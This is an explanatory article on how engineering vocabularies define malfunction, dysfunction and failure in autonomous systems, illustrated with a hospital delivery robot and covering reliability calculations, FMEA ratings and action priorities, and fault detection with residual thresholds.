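# Malfunction, Dysfunction and Failure in Autonomous Systems

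## Basic terms and an example robot

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person deciding each step. In a driverless car, for example, cameras, radar and laser scanners detect the road, software chooses a path, and motors steer and brake. A robot that moves shelves around a warehouse works the same way. A software agent, a program that works through a task on a computer by itself, is also an autonomous system. Its surroundings are files, web pages and messages, and its actions are commands.

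People who write about autonomous systems going wrong mostly use the words "malfunction", "dysfunction" and "failure". No standard appears to define all three together, and existing definitions overlap or conflict across engineering fields. A stalled robot, for example, can count as failed under one definition but as merely malfunctioning under another.

### Function, specification and operating conditions

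The example robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to the wards and then drives itself back to a charging dock. Suppose it is standing still in a corridor. A part may have burnt out, it may be waiting for a bed to pass, or a nurse may have pressed "hold". An onlooker who knows only what the robot is doing cannot tell whether something is wrong, because that requires comparing what it is doing with what it should be doing.

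The other half is the required function, which is what the robot must do according to its specification. Suppose the robot must carry up to 20 kg to a named ward within 15 minutes, without touching anyone or anything on the way, and then return to the dock. The specification must also state the operating conditions, meaning the places, loads and traffic for which the designers built the robot (here, dry and level hospital corridors). If a porter takes the robot out to a snowy car park and it slides into a kerb, we learn very little about whether it is in working order.

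Makers of driverless vehicles call the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work its operational design domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers of other AI systems define one too. She objects that nobody has said where general-purpose models are supposed to work, so an assessor faces an unmanageable number of possible uses and has no boundary to test against. That problem is worse for a software agent than for a hospital robot, which is confined to a building.

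A specification can itself be wrong, though. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from the specification, which is the document describing that function. Under the paper's definition, a system fails when it departs from its specification, and also when it follows a specification that has left something out. For example, a robot that delivers insulin on time to a ward that closed last week may have fully met its specification. The paper acknowledges that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only afterwards, from the consequences.

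### From fault to error to failure

The same paper also describes how events inside a machine lead to a visible problem. The account goes back to a committee that two computing bodies formed in 1980 to settle the vocabulary of fault-tolerant computing. Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, published a synthesis in 1985, and the 2004 paper develops it at much greater length.

A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service the user receives stops being correct. This use of "failure" is broad enough to include a single late delivery. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, at which point it becomes active.

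Suppose a programmer enters the width of one ward's doorway in the robot's map as 120 cm, when the real opening is 80 cm. The fault stays dormant for months because nobody on that ward orders anything. When an order comes in, the planning software uses the wrong width and plans to go through the doorway at full speed. The fault is now active, and the planned speed is an error. Ten metres before the door, the laser scanner measures the true opening, and the software replaces the plan with a slower one. The robot gets through and delivers the medicine on time, so there is no failure. This fault will never cause one as long as the scanner's measurement corrects the plan on every trip.

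Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may not cause a failure. One is redundancy, a second way of getting the same thing right, which designers may have included on purpose or by luck. The other is the system's behavior, since the wrong value may never be used or may be overwritten in time. They also point out that automatic compensation for errors can hide a gradual loss of the redundancy it relies on. In the hospital, the bad map entry is harmless only as long as the scanner works. If the scanner cuts out near that door, the robot hits the frame at full speed, and investigators find a typing mistake made many months earlier.

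The chain continues beyond the robot. A failed component is a fault in the machine that contains it, and a failed machine is an external fault for whatever depends on it, such as the ward's medication round. The chain can also be traced backwards, since one can always ask why the programmer mistyped. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a 2001 research report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes "fault" as a concept "that serves to stop recursion". Where the tracing stops depends on who is investigating. A repair shop can stop at a faulty circuit board, but a semiconductor physicist would want to know why the board failed.

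Other authorities order these terms differently. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines failure as the loss of ability to perform as required, an event that results in a faulty state of the item. Khlaaf follows a software engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error (which may be a human mistake) appears in the software as a fault, and encountering the fault can produce a failure.

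Some of this disagreement is only about where in the chain to start. An example in the 2001 report almost reconciles Laprie's order with the IEC's. A short circuit is a failure of the circuit, and it results in a dormant fault that may later cause a larger system to fail. But the IEC assigns the fault to the item that failed, while Laprie assigns it to the surrounding system, so an engineer copying entries between fault logs that use these different definitions can't just swap the labels.

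### Reliability and availability

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. The "time" can be hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the unit is stated, and the conditions include maintenance. A second entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, expresses this ability as R(t), the probability that an item working at time zero performs as required through time t.

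The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, λ (lambda). Over any short interval dt, a robot that is still working has a chance λ·dt of failing, however old it is. The surviving share of a large fleet then shrinks in proportion to itself, dR/dt = −λR, and since every robot works at the start, R(0) = 1. The solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The average time to a failure under this model is 1/λ, which engineers call the mean time between failures, or MTBF. Its companion is the mean time to repair, MTTR. Together they give the availability, the share of time for which the machine is fit to work:

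availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose the hospital's robot fails once per 2,000 hours on average and a repair takes 10 hours. Its failure rate is λ = 1/2,000 = 0.0005 per hour, and its reliability over 100 hours is R(100 h) = exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.951, so about 95 in 100 such robots would run that long without a failure. Availability is 2,000/2,010 ≈ 0.995, so a robot on duty around the clock would be out of service for about 44 hours a year.

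If a robot's MTBF is 2,000 hours, its chance of running that long without failing is R(2,000 h) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so nearly two such robots in three fail before then. High availability doesn't imply high reliability either. A second robot that fails on average every 200 hours and needs one hour's repair has the same availability as the first, since 200/201 = 2,000/2,010, but its chance of running 100 hours without failing is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The difference might not matter to a hospital that mostly wants a robot on duty, but it would matter to a nurse whose delivery is in a lift when the robot fails.

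The constant failure rate is an assumption, and a poor one for some parts. Wheels and bearings wear, so an old one is more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Software poses a more fundamental problem. Khlaaf argues that hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. Her example is two threads of a program that wrongly access one shared variable. She calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures. Engineers can still count crashes per thousand hours, but the count depends on the inputs the software received as well as on the software itself. If the robot moves to a different hospital, λ may change even if every part is in the same condition.

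### The robot in four conditions

Four robots of the same model are in trouble.

- (a) A motor controller has burnt out. The robot has stopped, and it will not move until somebody repairs it.
- (b) A laser scanner drops out for a few seconds at a time. The robot slows or hesitates, the picture comes back, and it carries on.
- (c) This one robot misses its charging dock in 8 of 100 attempts. The norm for the fleet is 1 in 100.
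- (d) The robot does not see glass doors, because the scanner's light passes through them. Neither does any other robot of the model.

The burnt-out controller is a failure in the working sense that the word will carry from here on: the system loses its ability to perform a required function until someone repairs or resets it. The scanner that comes and goes is a malfunction, meaning that the system performs its function irregularly or intermittently while it keeps operating. (Control engineers drew more or less this line in 1997.)

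The robot that misses its dock is dysfunctional because it performs its function less reliably, or less well, than people can justifiably expect of its type. This is close to how some philosophers of technology define dysfunction. The judgment depends on comparing the robot with the rest of the fleet. A single missed dock would not be evidence of dysfunction, since healthy robots also miss one time in a hundred. But this robot missed eight times in a hundred attempts. If its true rate were also 1 in 100 and its attempts were independent, it would miss eight or more times in only about one in 120,000 runs of a hundred attempts. If the whole fleet missed 8 in 100, this robot would not count as dysfunctional.

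The robot's inability to detect glass doors fits none of the three terms. The robot never had this ability, so it has not lost it. It misses glass doors every time, so the problem is not intermittent. Nor is the robot a defective example of its type. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "functional insufficiency" for shortcomings that are present even though every part works as designed.

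The choice of word also affects the reliability figures. Suppose the scanner drops out for three seconds after every hour of normal running. If each dropout counts as a failure, the MTBF is one hour and the chance of getting through 100 hours is exp(−100), which is effectively zero. Availability is still 3,600/3,603, or 0.999, better than that of the robot that breaks down every 2,000 hours. If dropouts do not count as failures, they do not affect the reliability figure. Two manufacturers could therefore publish very different figures for the same scanner while both following a respectable definition.

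### Who uses which word for what

Definitions of "failure" differ partly on whether the loss of function must be permanent. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), uses the word only for a permanent interruption. Fraunhofer's *Failure*, a page of official definitions from several countries and agencies, includes an Egyptian definition that also covers temporary interruptions.

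The same page quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which says a component fails when it becomes unable to function, whether or not it is needed at that moment. If the robot's emergency brake seizes overnight while the robot is charging, the brake has already failed by the agency's definition. Avižienis and colleagues would say the robot has not failed, because it has not yet delivered bad service to anyone. A nuclear regulator has obvious reasons to prefer the stricter definition, because safety equipment is idle most of the time.

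"Malfunction" can have a narrow or a very broad meaning. Electropedia's *malfunction* entry (2013) covers any situation in which electrical equipment does not perform its intended function, and lists reasons including failed components, vibration, software errors and condensation. Avižienis and colleagues mention the word only in passing, as a convenient label for some class of failures. "Dysfunction" is the least established of the three as an engineering term. The *Dysfunction* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, uses the definition from the technical report ISO/TR 12489, which is impaired or abnormal functioning. According to a note in the entry, the word comes mainly from medicine, and technologists now often use it as a more generic term than "failure" or "fault". The philosophers use it in almost the opposite way, as the most specific of these terms.

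| Word | Who uses it | Meaning | Which of the robot's troubles it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Avižienis and colleagues | Any event in which the service stops being correct | Burnt-out controller; dropouts that disturb a delivery; every missed dock; glass doors, if people expected the robot to see them |
| Failure | IFAC | Permanent interruption of the ability to perform a required function | Burnt-out controller |
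| Failure | Egyptian definition, in Fraunhofer | Temporary or permanent end of that ability | Burnt-out controller; dropouts |
| Malfunction | IFAC | Intermittent irregularity in fulfilling a desired function | Dropouts |
| Malfunction | Electropedia | Equipment does not perform its intended function, for any of a range of reasons | Potentially all four |
| Dysfunction | ISO/TR 12489, in the IADC Lexicon | Impaired or abnormal functioning | Burnt-out controller, dropouts and missed docks; glass doors are arguable |
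| Dysfunction | Some philosophers of technology | One unit falls short of what its type justifies | Missed docks |

The last column is an interpretation of the definitions, and it is least certain for the glass doors. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, again taken from ISO/TR 12489, describes systematic failures as the result of pre-existing faults, and says that software bugs cause a failure when the input data activate them. Applying the same conditions again reproduces such a failure. This robot meets the same conditions every time it approaches a glass door, so an engineer who regards the missing ability as a fault would log a failure each time.

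The 2001 report reaches the same conclusion by considering an incomplete specification. If the specifier forgets to describe a function, the builders leave it out, and a failure occurs when someone first needs it. In contrast, Electropedia's *failure* (2020), an entry from the IEC's lighting vocabulary, defines the word as the termination of an ability. The robot could never see glass, so its inability to do so would hardly be a failure under that definition. A note to the entry also excludes items consisting only of software, which would mean that software agents cannot fail.

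## The view that failure is the only category needed

One way to resolve the conflicting definitions is to call everything that goes wrong a failure and record the finer distinctions under that heading. David J. Smith, a British reliability engineer, has argued for this since at least 1981. His *Understanding Terms and Jargon* (Smith, 1981) allows only one definition of failure: "non-conformance to some defined performance criterion". Words such as "defect", "malfunction" and "fault", he argues, merely include or exclude failures by type, cause, degree or use. He grants that they matter in contract clauses and in sorting data, but he doesn't want them to obscure the main point. He kept the definition almost word for word in the chapter of the same name in the eighth edition of his handbook.

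This sense of "failure" is much wider than a lasting loss of function. Smith defends it by arguing that a failure is a departure from a specification, so anyone who defines two types of failure must have two specifications in mind. Of the two manufacturers with different reliability figures for the same scanner, one may require a picture without gaps, while the other tolerates gaps of up to five seconds. The three-second dropouts violate the first criterion but meet the second. Each criterion gives one reliability figure, and a buyer can ask which criterion the manufacturer used, so nobody has to settle whether a dropout is "really" a failure or a malfunction.

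The criterion can also be a rate. If the hospital requires the robot to find its charging dock in at least 98 of 100 attempts, one miss does not violate the requirement, but eight misses do. Avižienis and colleagues call it a dependability failure when a system's individual failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

The glossary in the seventh edition of Smith's handbook, *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, sorts failures by cause, such as misuse, wear, design and software, and by type, such as sudden, intermittent and gradual. These lists are enough to describe all four of the hospital's troubled robots. The burnt-out controller is a sudden failure, and the scanner that works only some of the time is an intermittent one. The missed docks may be a gradual failure, if a sensor is drifting. The inability to see glass doors is a design failure, which the glossary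 attributes to "an intrinsic weakness".

But the same glossary gives two definitions of failure, joined by "OR", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is only one. One is non-conformance and the other is the termination of an ability. The second, like the IEC's lighting definition, would exclude collisions with glass doors. A robot that drives into a glass door clearly breaks the requirement to touch nothing on the way, so the single-category view needs the non-conformance definition.

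### Sorting failures by mode

A failure mode is the way a function is lost or goes wrong. Rausand's lecture slides on reliability, *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes are no output, too little output, too much output, and too much fluctuation. An engineer can derive all four from the requirement without opening the pump. Rausand complains that some data sources list corrosion as a failure mode. Corrosion is a physical process that may cause a failure mode, but it does not describe a lost function.

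His slides also arrange failures in a tree. The first split is between intermittent and extended failures, which is close to the distinction control engineers make between malfunction and failure. Extended failures are divided into partial and complete, and each of those into sudden and gradual. He calls a complete, sudden failure "catastrophic" and a partial, gradual one "degraded".

Avižienis and colleagues classify each service failure from four viewpoints, one of which is what is wrong with the service. A robot that brings the right medicines to the wrong ward has a content failure. One that arrives after 25 minutes instead of 15 has a timing failure, as does one that arrives too early. When content and timing are both wrong, the failure is a halt if the robot has stopped doing anything, or erratic if it is still active but keeps moving back and forth between two doors.

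Another viewpoint is detectability. A failure is signalled if the robot stops and sends an alarm to the pharmacy, and unsignalled if it stops silently in a lift. The alarm can also go wrong, by staying silent or by sounding when the robot is fine. Consistency matters when a system has several users. The pharmacy's screen may show a delivery as complete while the ward's screen shows it as still on the way, so that the two groups perceive different failures, or one perceives none. The last viewpoint is severity. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude larger.

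Designers can use these distinctions to choose how a machine fails. A system is "fail-halt" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and "fail-safe" if its failures are all minor. A robot that always stops when its scanner stops working is fail-halt, but it is not fail-safe if it can stop where it blocks a fire exit.

Car makers use a shorter list. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that lists seven ways a function can fail. The definitions below follow the summary in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024). The robot examples are illustrations.

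| Failure mode | Meaning | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| No function | The item does not work, or stops suddenly | The motor controller burns out |
| Partial function | Some performance is missing | The robot moves 12 kg but stalls at 20 kg |
| Degraded function | Performance falls over time | Deliveries get slower as the battery ages |
| Intermittent function | The function starts and stops at random | The scanner drops out |
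| Unintended function | The item acts without a command, or at the wrong time | The robot drives off while a nurse is loading it |
| Exceeding function | Operation goes above an acceptable threshold | The robot drives too fast for a corridor |
| Delayed function | The action comes after the intended interval | The robot brakes half a second late |

According to Campean and colleagues, the exceeding and delayed functions are new compared with earlier versions, and the handbook does not present the list as complete. The list does not cover severity or whether anyone notices the failure, because the analysis that uses it has separate ratings for those.

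### Failure mode and effects analysis on the robot

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team examines a design, usually before it is built, and works out how each function could fail, what would follow and what to fix first. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the VDA's quality management centre (QMC), describes the joint handbook's seven-step procedure.

The team first plans the work and sets its boundaries. For the hospital robot, the team might include the charging dock and leave out the building's lifts. Records from an earlier robot can be a starting point. In the second step, structure analysis, the team breaks the machine into parts, here the drive, the scanner, the planning software and the docking system. In the third step, function analysis, the team assigns each part its functions and requirements. For example, the scanner must detect any obstacle in the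 robot's path early enough for the robot to stop.

In the fourth step, failure analysis, the team links each function's failure modes to their effects one level up and their causes one level down. According to an article in the trade magazine Quality Digest, effects, modes and causes cascade through the levels of a product. A burnt-out controller is a cause to the team studying the whole robot, but a failure mode to the controller's supplier. Similarly, whether an event counts as a fault or a failure in the chain from fault to error to failure depends on the level being studied.

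In the fifth step, risk analysis, the team gives each chain three ratings from 1 to 10. The scales used here come from VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), which presents a non-binding draft that may differ from the final handbook.

- Severity (S) is 10 if the effect endangers people, 8 if the vehicle loses an essential function, 7 if such a function gets worse, and 4 if most customers would find the look, sound or feel unacceptable.
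- Occurrence (O) is 1 for a mature design with a long history free of failures. It is 10 for a technology without operating experience, or for one whose operating conditions vary too widely to predict.
- Detection (D) concerns tests before production starts, and a high number is bad. It is 2 if simulation and physical testing would find the cause with high confidence, and 9 if there is only a general test that no one designed to find it.

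A team might fill in five rows like this, reading "robot" for "vehicle". The ratings are invented.

| Failure mode and cause | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D | Draft action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No function: controller overheats | Robot stops; medicine does not arrive | 8 | 4 | 4 | 128 | Medium |
| Intermittent function: loose scanner connector | Robot hesitates; deliveries are late | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 | High |
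| Partial function: scanner's light passes through glass | Robot hits a glass door | 10 | 5 | 9 | 450 | High |
| Unintended function: software ignores the "hold" button | Robot drives off and injures a nurse | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| Degraded function: wheels squeal as they wear | Patients complain at night | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 | Medium |

In the sixth step, which the handbook calls optimization, the team chooses actions, gives each one an owner and a deadline, and later confirms that each one worked. Adding an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass would lower the occurrence rating in the third row. The severity would stay at 10, because hitting a door would be just as dangerous. AIAG's (2020) corrections to the handbook add that the priority does not fall if nobody acts. The seventh step is to document and communicate the results.

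### Why the ratings are no longer multiplied

For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN) and addressed the highest numbers first. In the robot's table, this ranks the overheating controller (128) above the robot driving off while a nurse is loading it (120), and driving off ties with squealing wheels.

The ratings are ordinal, so they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest calls the multiplication invalid for this reason, since it assumes a distance between the ranks that no one has defined. The result depends on how people happened to number the scale. If the committee had changed only the label of the top severity level, from 10 to 12, the order of the levels and everyone's judgement of both problems would be the same. But the robot that drives off would now score 12 × 6 ×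 2 = 144 and overtake the controller at 128.

RPNs have other oddities. They run from 1 to 1,000, but another article in Quality Digest points out that only 120 different values are possible. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. Twenty-four combinations of ratings give an RPN of 120, ranging from failures that are deadly but easy to catch to failures that are trivial but hard to catch.

The joint handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low, which the team looks up in a table. Severity counts most. In the 2018 draft, any effect with a severity rating of 9 or 10 and an occurrence rating of 6 or more has high priority, however good the tests are. At high priority, the team must find a way to improve prevention or detection, or justify in writing why the existing controls are adequate. At medium priority it should do so, and at low priority it could. According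 to the draft, these levels rank the need for action, not the risk itself. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook.

A lookup table uses only the order of the ratings, so it avoids the arithmetical mistake. But the ratings are just as subjective, and a small change in one can cause a large change in priority. If the team rated detection of the overheating controller at 5 instead of 4, its priority would jump from medium to high. On the occurrence scale, an autonomous machine's new perception system fits the description of a 10 almost by default if it has to work in unpredictable surroundings, so every dangerous effect it could cause would have high priority. That may well be right, but it doesn't help the team decide where to begin.

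The handbook's supplement for machines that monitor themselves in service rates how often a cause occurs in use and how reliably the machine or its driver notices and responds before harm is done. In the draft, a problem with a severity of 10 that occurs "occasionally" keeps its high priority even if the monitoring is nearly perfect. The reason given is that the product then meets its safety requirements but not its reliability requirements, and that the constant warnings and workshop visits put the maker's reputation at risk.

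### Extending the modes to AI components

The seven modes suit quantities such as force and speed. Campean and colleagues asked whether the modes also suit a machine-learning component, whose output is often a label. They separate continuous variables, such as a distance in metres, from categorical ones, such as the speed limit on a road sign. A label is right, wrong or missing. It cannot be excessive or degrade gradually, so they drop the exceeding and degraded functions for categorical outputs and classify a wrong label as partial function.

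Campean and colleagues also add an eighth mode, early function. Engineers could already fit an early output into the old list, but one team might call it unintended and another intermittent. A separate entry prompts teams to consider early outputs and makes them more likely to classify them the same way. For late outputs, on their reading, the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues makes the seriousness of a delay depend on its consequences. They object that engineers would then judge the mode and the effect at the same time, which could bias the engineers' judgment of the effect. They want the specification to set the maximum acceptable delay in advance.

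The case study is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers of such cars have complained of missed signs and of harsh braking after the system detected a limit that was too low. In the analysis, the sign reader is a black box with two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to the sign, and it must finish processing each image before the next arrives. Examining the modes for each output separately reveals combinations that an engineer might overlook, such as a correct speed limit with an overestimated distance.

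Campean and colleagues report that the categories worked well, and describe the case study as a preliminary validation. It shows that people who know the scheme can apply it to one feature on paper, but not that separate teams would agree more often or find failures they would otherwise have missed. Agreement between teams was the main reason for adding early function. The scheme's treatment of wrong labels is also rather coarse. Reading an 80 sign as 30 and reading a 30 sign as 80 are both partial functions, though the first makes the car brake hard and the second makes it speed. The difference appears only when the team writes down the effects.

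### From a report to a repair

FMEA deals with failures that a team can imagine, while engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) for failures that actually happen. The process is a loop in which someone reports what the machine did and under what conditions, an analyst looks for the cause, an engineer chooses a correction, and the organisation keeps the report open until later data confirm that the correction worked.

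Suppose the hospital collects 40 reports of robots stopped in corridors. Technicians trace 25 of them to loose scanner connectors and 10 to burnt-out controllers. In the other 5 cases, the robot was correctly waiting for a bed to pass. The maker fits a locking connector to every robot. If there are still about 10 controller stops over the next period of the same length but almost no connector stops, the engineers can close the connector reports. If the connector stops continue, the diagnosis was wrong or the new part is no better, and the engineers start the analysis again. They also add the findings to the FMEA, where they can use the actual counts to correct a guessed occurrence rating.

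Without such a loop, a maker may not know how reliable its product is. Smith's handbook, *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, describes suppliers of good equipment who struggle to prove its reliability when a contract requires it, because they had no procedure for reporting failures and so have no record of them.

### Does one label hide the remedy?

The main objection to a single category is practical. A maintenance manager who hears that four robots have "failed" does not know what to do about any of them. The first needs a new controller, the second needs a tighter connector, and the third probably needs its docking sensor recalibrated. The fourth needs a design change, because every robot of its model has the same trouble with glass and new parts would not help. If the report used separate words for these problems, the manager would at least have some idea of what kind of fix each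 robot needs.

Smith's side can reply that a competent log records the failure mode and the cause as well as the word "failed", and that these details are more informative than "malfunction" or "dysfunction". A technician who reads "intermittent function, loose connector" knows which tool to bring. The cause can also show who needs to deal with the failure. AIAG distinguishes an FMEA of the design from an FMEA of the manufacturing process. A sensor that a worker fitted crookedly on one robot belongs in the process FMEA, while a scanner that no robot of the model can use on glass belongs in the design FMEA.

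This reply is good, but it works only when the cause is known. A nurse who finds a robot standing in a corridor can report the mode, but a burnt-out controller, a software lock-up and several other causes could all produce it. The cause can be recorded only after an analysis, if anyone does one. The broader terms do not solve this problem either, because a nurse cannot tell from a stationary robot whether the loss of function will last.

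Software makes the reply harder to apply. Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, also distinguish failure mode, cause and effect, and list 29 failure modes for software functions. They warn that a program can reliably do what its programmers specified when doing so is unsafe, and that a number can be correct in general but wrong for the circumstances. Whether this is a failure in Smith's sense depends on the criterion. If the robot's planning software follows its own specification and steers the robot into a patient, the robot still violates its specification, which forbids touching anyone. An engineer can log a failure of the robot and give the software's specification as the cause.

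That works only because someone wrote the rule about touching people. The robot that delivers insulin to the closed ward may not break any written criterion at any level. Avižienis and colleagues can still call this a failure, but under Smith's definition there is no failure to log until someone adds a criterion, and by then the insulin has already been left outside an empty ward for some time.

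## The view that malfunction and failure differ in duration and degree

Control engineers use different terms for a delivery robot that has stopped permanently and one that will start again. IFAC's glossary, which Isermann and Ballé published in 1997, reserves "failure" for the permanent loss of a required function and "malfunction" for an intermittent irregularity. A fault, which is an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition, can cause either.

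This division is appealing because it helps people decide how to respond to a fault. A burnt-out motor controller is a failure and needs a technician, while a scanner that drops out for three seconds is a malfunction that the robot should be able to cope with until the scanner recovers.

But some problems fit neither definition well. Suppose a worn motor constantly limits the robot to half its usual speed. The problem isn't intermittent, and the robot can still deliver medicine. To describe this problem, we need some measure of how badly the robot performs, as well as how long the problem lasts.

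### Parhami's six levels

*From Defects to Failures*, Parhami's late-1980s paper on dependable computing, supplies such a measure. It distinguishes six levels at which something can be wrong with a computer system, from its components up to the results it delivers. A system can therefore be in seven states, including the ideal one, and Parhami illustrates the six non-ideal states with a car's brakes.

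| State | In the car | Countermeasures in a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | A joint in the brake-fluid pipe is weak | Component screening, preventive maintenance |
| Faulty | The joint breaks | Fault testing, duplicate circuits |
| Erroneous | The fluid level drops dangerously low | Error detection and recovery, error-correcting codes |
| Malfunctioning | The driver presses the pedal and the pressure is too low | On-line monitoring, spare resources, voting |
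| Degraded | Braking takes more force, or slows the car less | Software that manages the reduced performance |
| Failed | The car does not slow or stop when it has to | External monitoring, replacement of the whole system |

The states become easier to recognise further down the table. Only a careful inspection would reveal the broken joint, but anyone can tell that the car did not stop. Parhami points out that a failed system may still be running but not delivering what people expect of it. He rejects the word "crash" for the last level because, like aeroplanes, computers designed to lose performance gradually "fail much more often than they crash".

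The half-speed robot is degraded on this scale. Malfunction comes before failure here too, but Parhami's order has nothing to do with time, so a malfunction can't simply be treated as a short, mild failure. The low brake pressure is a malfunction even though it will last until somebody replaces the pipe. If the brakes cut out for one second and the car hits a wall, that is a failure for Parhami, but a malfunction under IFAC's definition if the brakes then recover. Someone who calls an event "only a malfunction" may mean that it was brief or that it stayed inside a subsystem, and only the second meaning implies that nobody outside noticed.

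### Detecting, isolating and identifying a fault

IFAC divides diagnosis into steps. Fault detection establishes that a fault is present, and when. Fault isolation then determines its kind and location. Fault identification follows isolation and determines the fault's size and how it changes over time.

Suppose the software detects a fault because the robot's wheel sensor reports a lower speed than predicted. The laser scanner can also estimate speed, from how quickly the walls go by. If the scanner's estimate is normal, the wheel sensor is probably wrong. If the scanner also gives the lower speed, the robot really is slow, and the technician should check for a problem with the motor or battery, or a dragging brake. The software then identifies the fault by tracking whether the shortfall stays constant, grows, or comes and goes.

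Whether the robot has a malfunction or a failure depends on that last step, so the robot has to react before anyone knows which term applies.

Faults are harder to isolate when machines share data. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Doostmohammadian and Rabiee, 2026) studies traffic in which connected autonomous cars jointly track the human-driven cars around them. Each autonomous car measures only some of these cars and gets data on the rest from its neighbours, so one bad sensor distorts the neighbours' calculations too. The paper's method adjusts how strongly each car corrects its estimates, so that the discrepancy at the faulty car exceeds its neighbours' by a set factor. It assumes at least one trustworthy measurement of every human-driven car.

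### Residuals and alarm thresholds

The discrepancy is a residual, the difference between what a sensor measures and what a mathematical model of the machine predicts. IFAC calls the underlying idea analytic redundancy. The maker calculates the expected speed (from the motor current and the load, say) and checks the speed sensor against it instead of buying a second sensor.

Suppose the model predicts a speed of 1.00 m/s and the wheel sensor measures 0.82 m/s. The residual is 0.18 m/s. The sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and the engineers have set the alarm at three standard deviations, or 0.15 m/s. Since 0.18 is more than 0.15, the alarm sounds.

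With Gaussian noise, a healthy robot exceeds a threshold of three standard deviations in 0.27% of samples. At 10 samples a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 97 false alarms an hour. This rate also depends heavily on the noise estimate. If the true standard deviation is 0.06 rather than the estimated 0.05, the same threshold gives nearly 450 false alarms an hour.

Doostmohammadian and Rabiee say that a residual above three standard deviations implies a fault probability of more than 99.7%. This wording is misleading because 99.7% is the chance that a healthy sensor stays below the threshold on one sample, not the chance that an alarm is genuine. If our robot has one real fault a day, there will be more than 2,300 false alarms for each real one.

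One remedy is to sound the alarm only after three exceedances in a row. If the samples are independent, the chance of three together is 0.0027³, or about 2 in 100 million, and the rate falls to about 0.0007 false alarms an hour, or one in roughly two months of continuous running. The rule will filter out far fewer false alarms if the samples are not independent, as when a rough patch of floor shakes the wheel for half a second and throws off several samples in a row.

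The rule reduces false alarms but makes detection slower and less reliable. It can miss any dropout shorter than 0.3 seconds, because a dropout shorter than 0.2 seconds never produces three bad samples, and one between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds does so only if the timing is right. Small speed errors also take longer to detect. The alarm takes about 0.6 seconds on average if the robot is actually 0.18 m/s too slow, but about 30 seconds if it is 0.10 m/s too slow, because most samples then stay below the threshold.

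Adding up evidence over time works better for small, steady faults. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee describe a detector that sums squared residuals, scaled by the noise, over a sliding window. Over ten samples from a healthy robot, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 only once in a thousand windows. A constant shortfall of 0.10 m/s raises the average to 50, so a robot that checks the sum once a second will usually detect the fault within a second or two. It will also raise three or four false alarms an hour. A longer window reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults.

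Changing the window doesn't help if the model is wrong. When the robot climbs a ramp that the model doesn't include, it slows down and the residual grows, even though every part works. IFAC calls this kind of unknown input a disturbance. Engineers usually measure the disturbance, for example with a tilt sensor, and add it to the model.

### Responses to malfunctions

If the trouble is likely to pass, the machine can try again, smooth over the gap or rely on something else in the meantime.

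Trying again takes less effort than other ways of recovering from a malfunction. When a web page doesn't load, a software agent can request it a second time. But a retry is only safe if repeating the action is harmless. If an agent resends a payment because it received no confirmation, it may pay the bill twice, since the first payment may have gone through and only the confirmation failed.

Filtering keeps a machine from reacting to a single odd reading. *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale driverless racing car that compares speed readings from several sources and uses a time window so that isolated spikes do not trigger a response. How long a machine can safely wait depends on what it is doing. In 0.3 seconds, the hospital robot travels 30 cm, while the racing car travels 21 metres at its top speed of about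 256 km/h.

Voting needs at least three sources, because a disagreement between two scanners shows that something is wrong but not which scanner is faulty. With three, the two that agree can outvote the third. If each scanner on the robot drops out for three seconds after every hour of running, a continuously running robot with one scanner is without usable scanner data for about 7.3 hours a year. With three scanners, of which any two are enough, it is without usable data for about 66 seconds a year, provided the scanners drop out independently.

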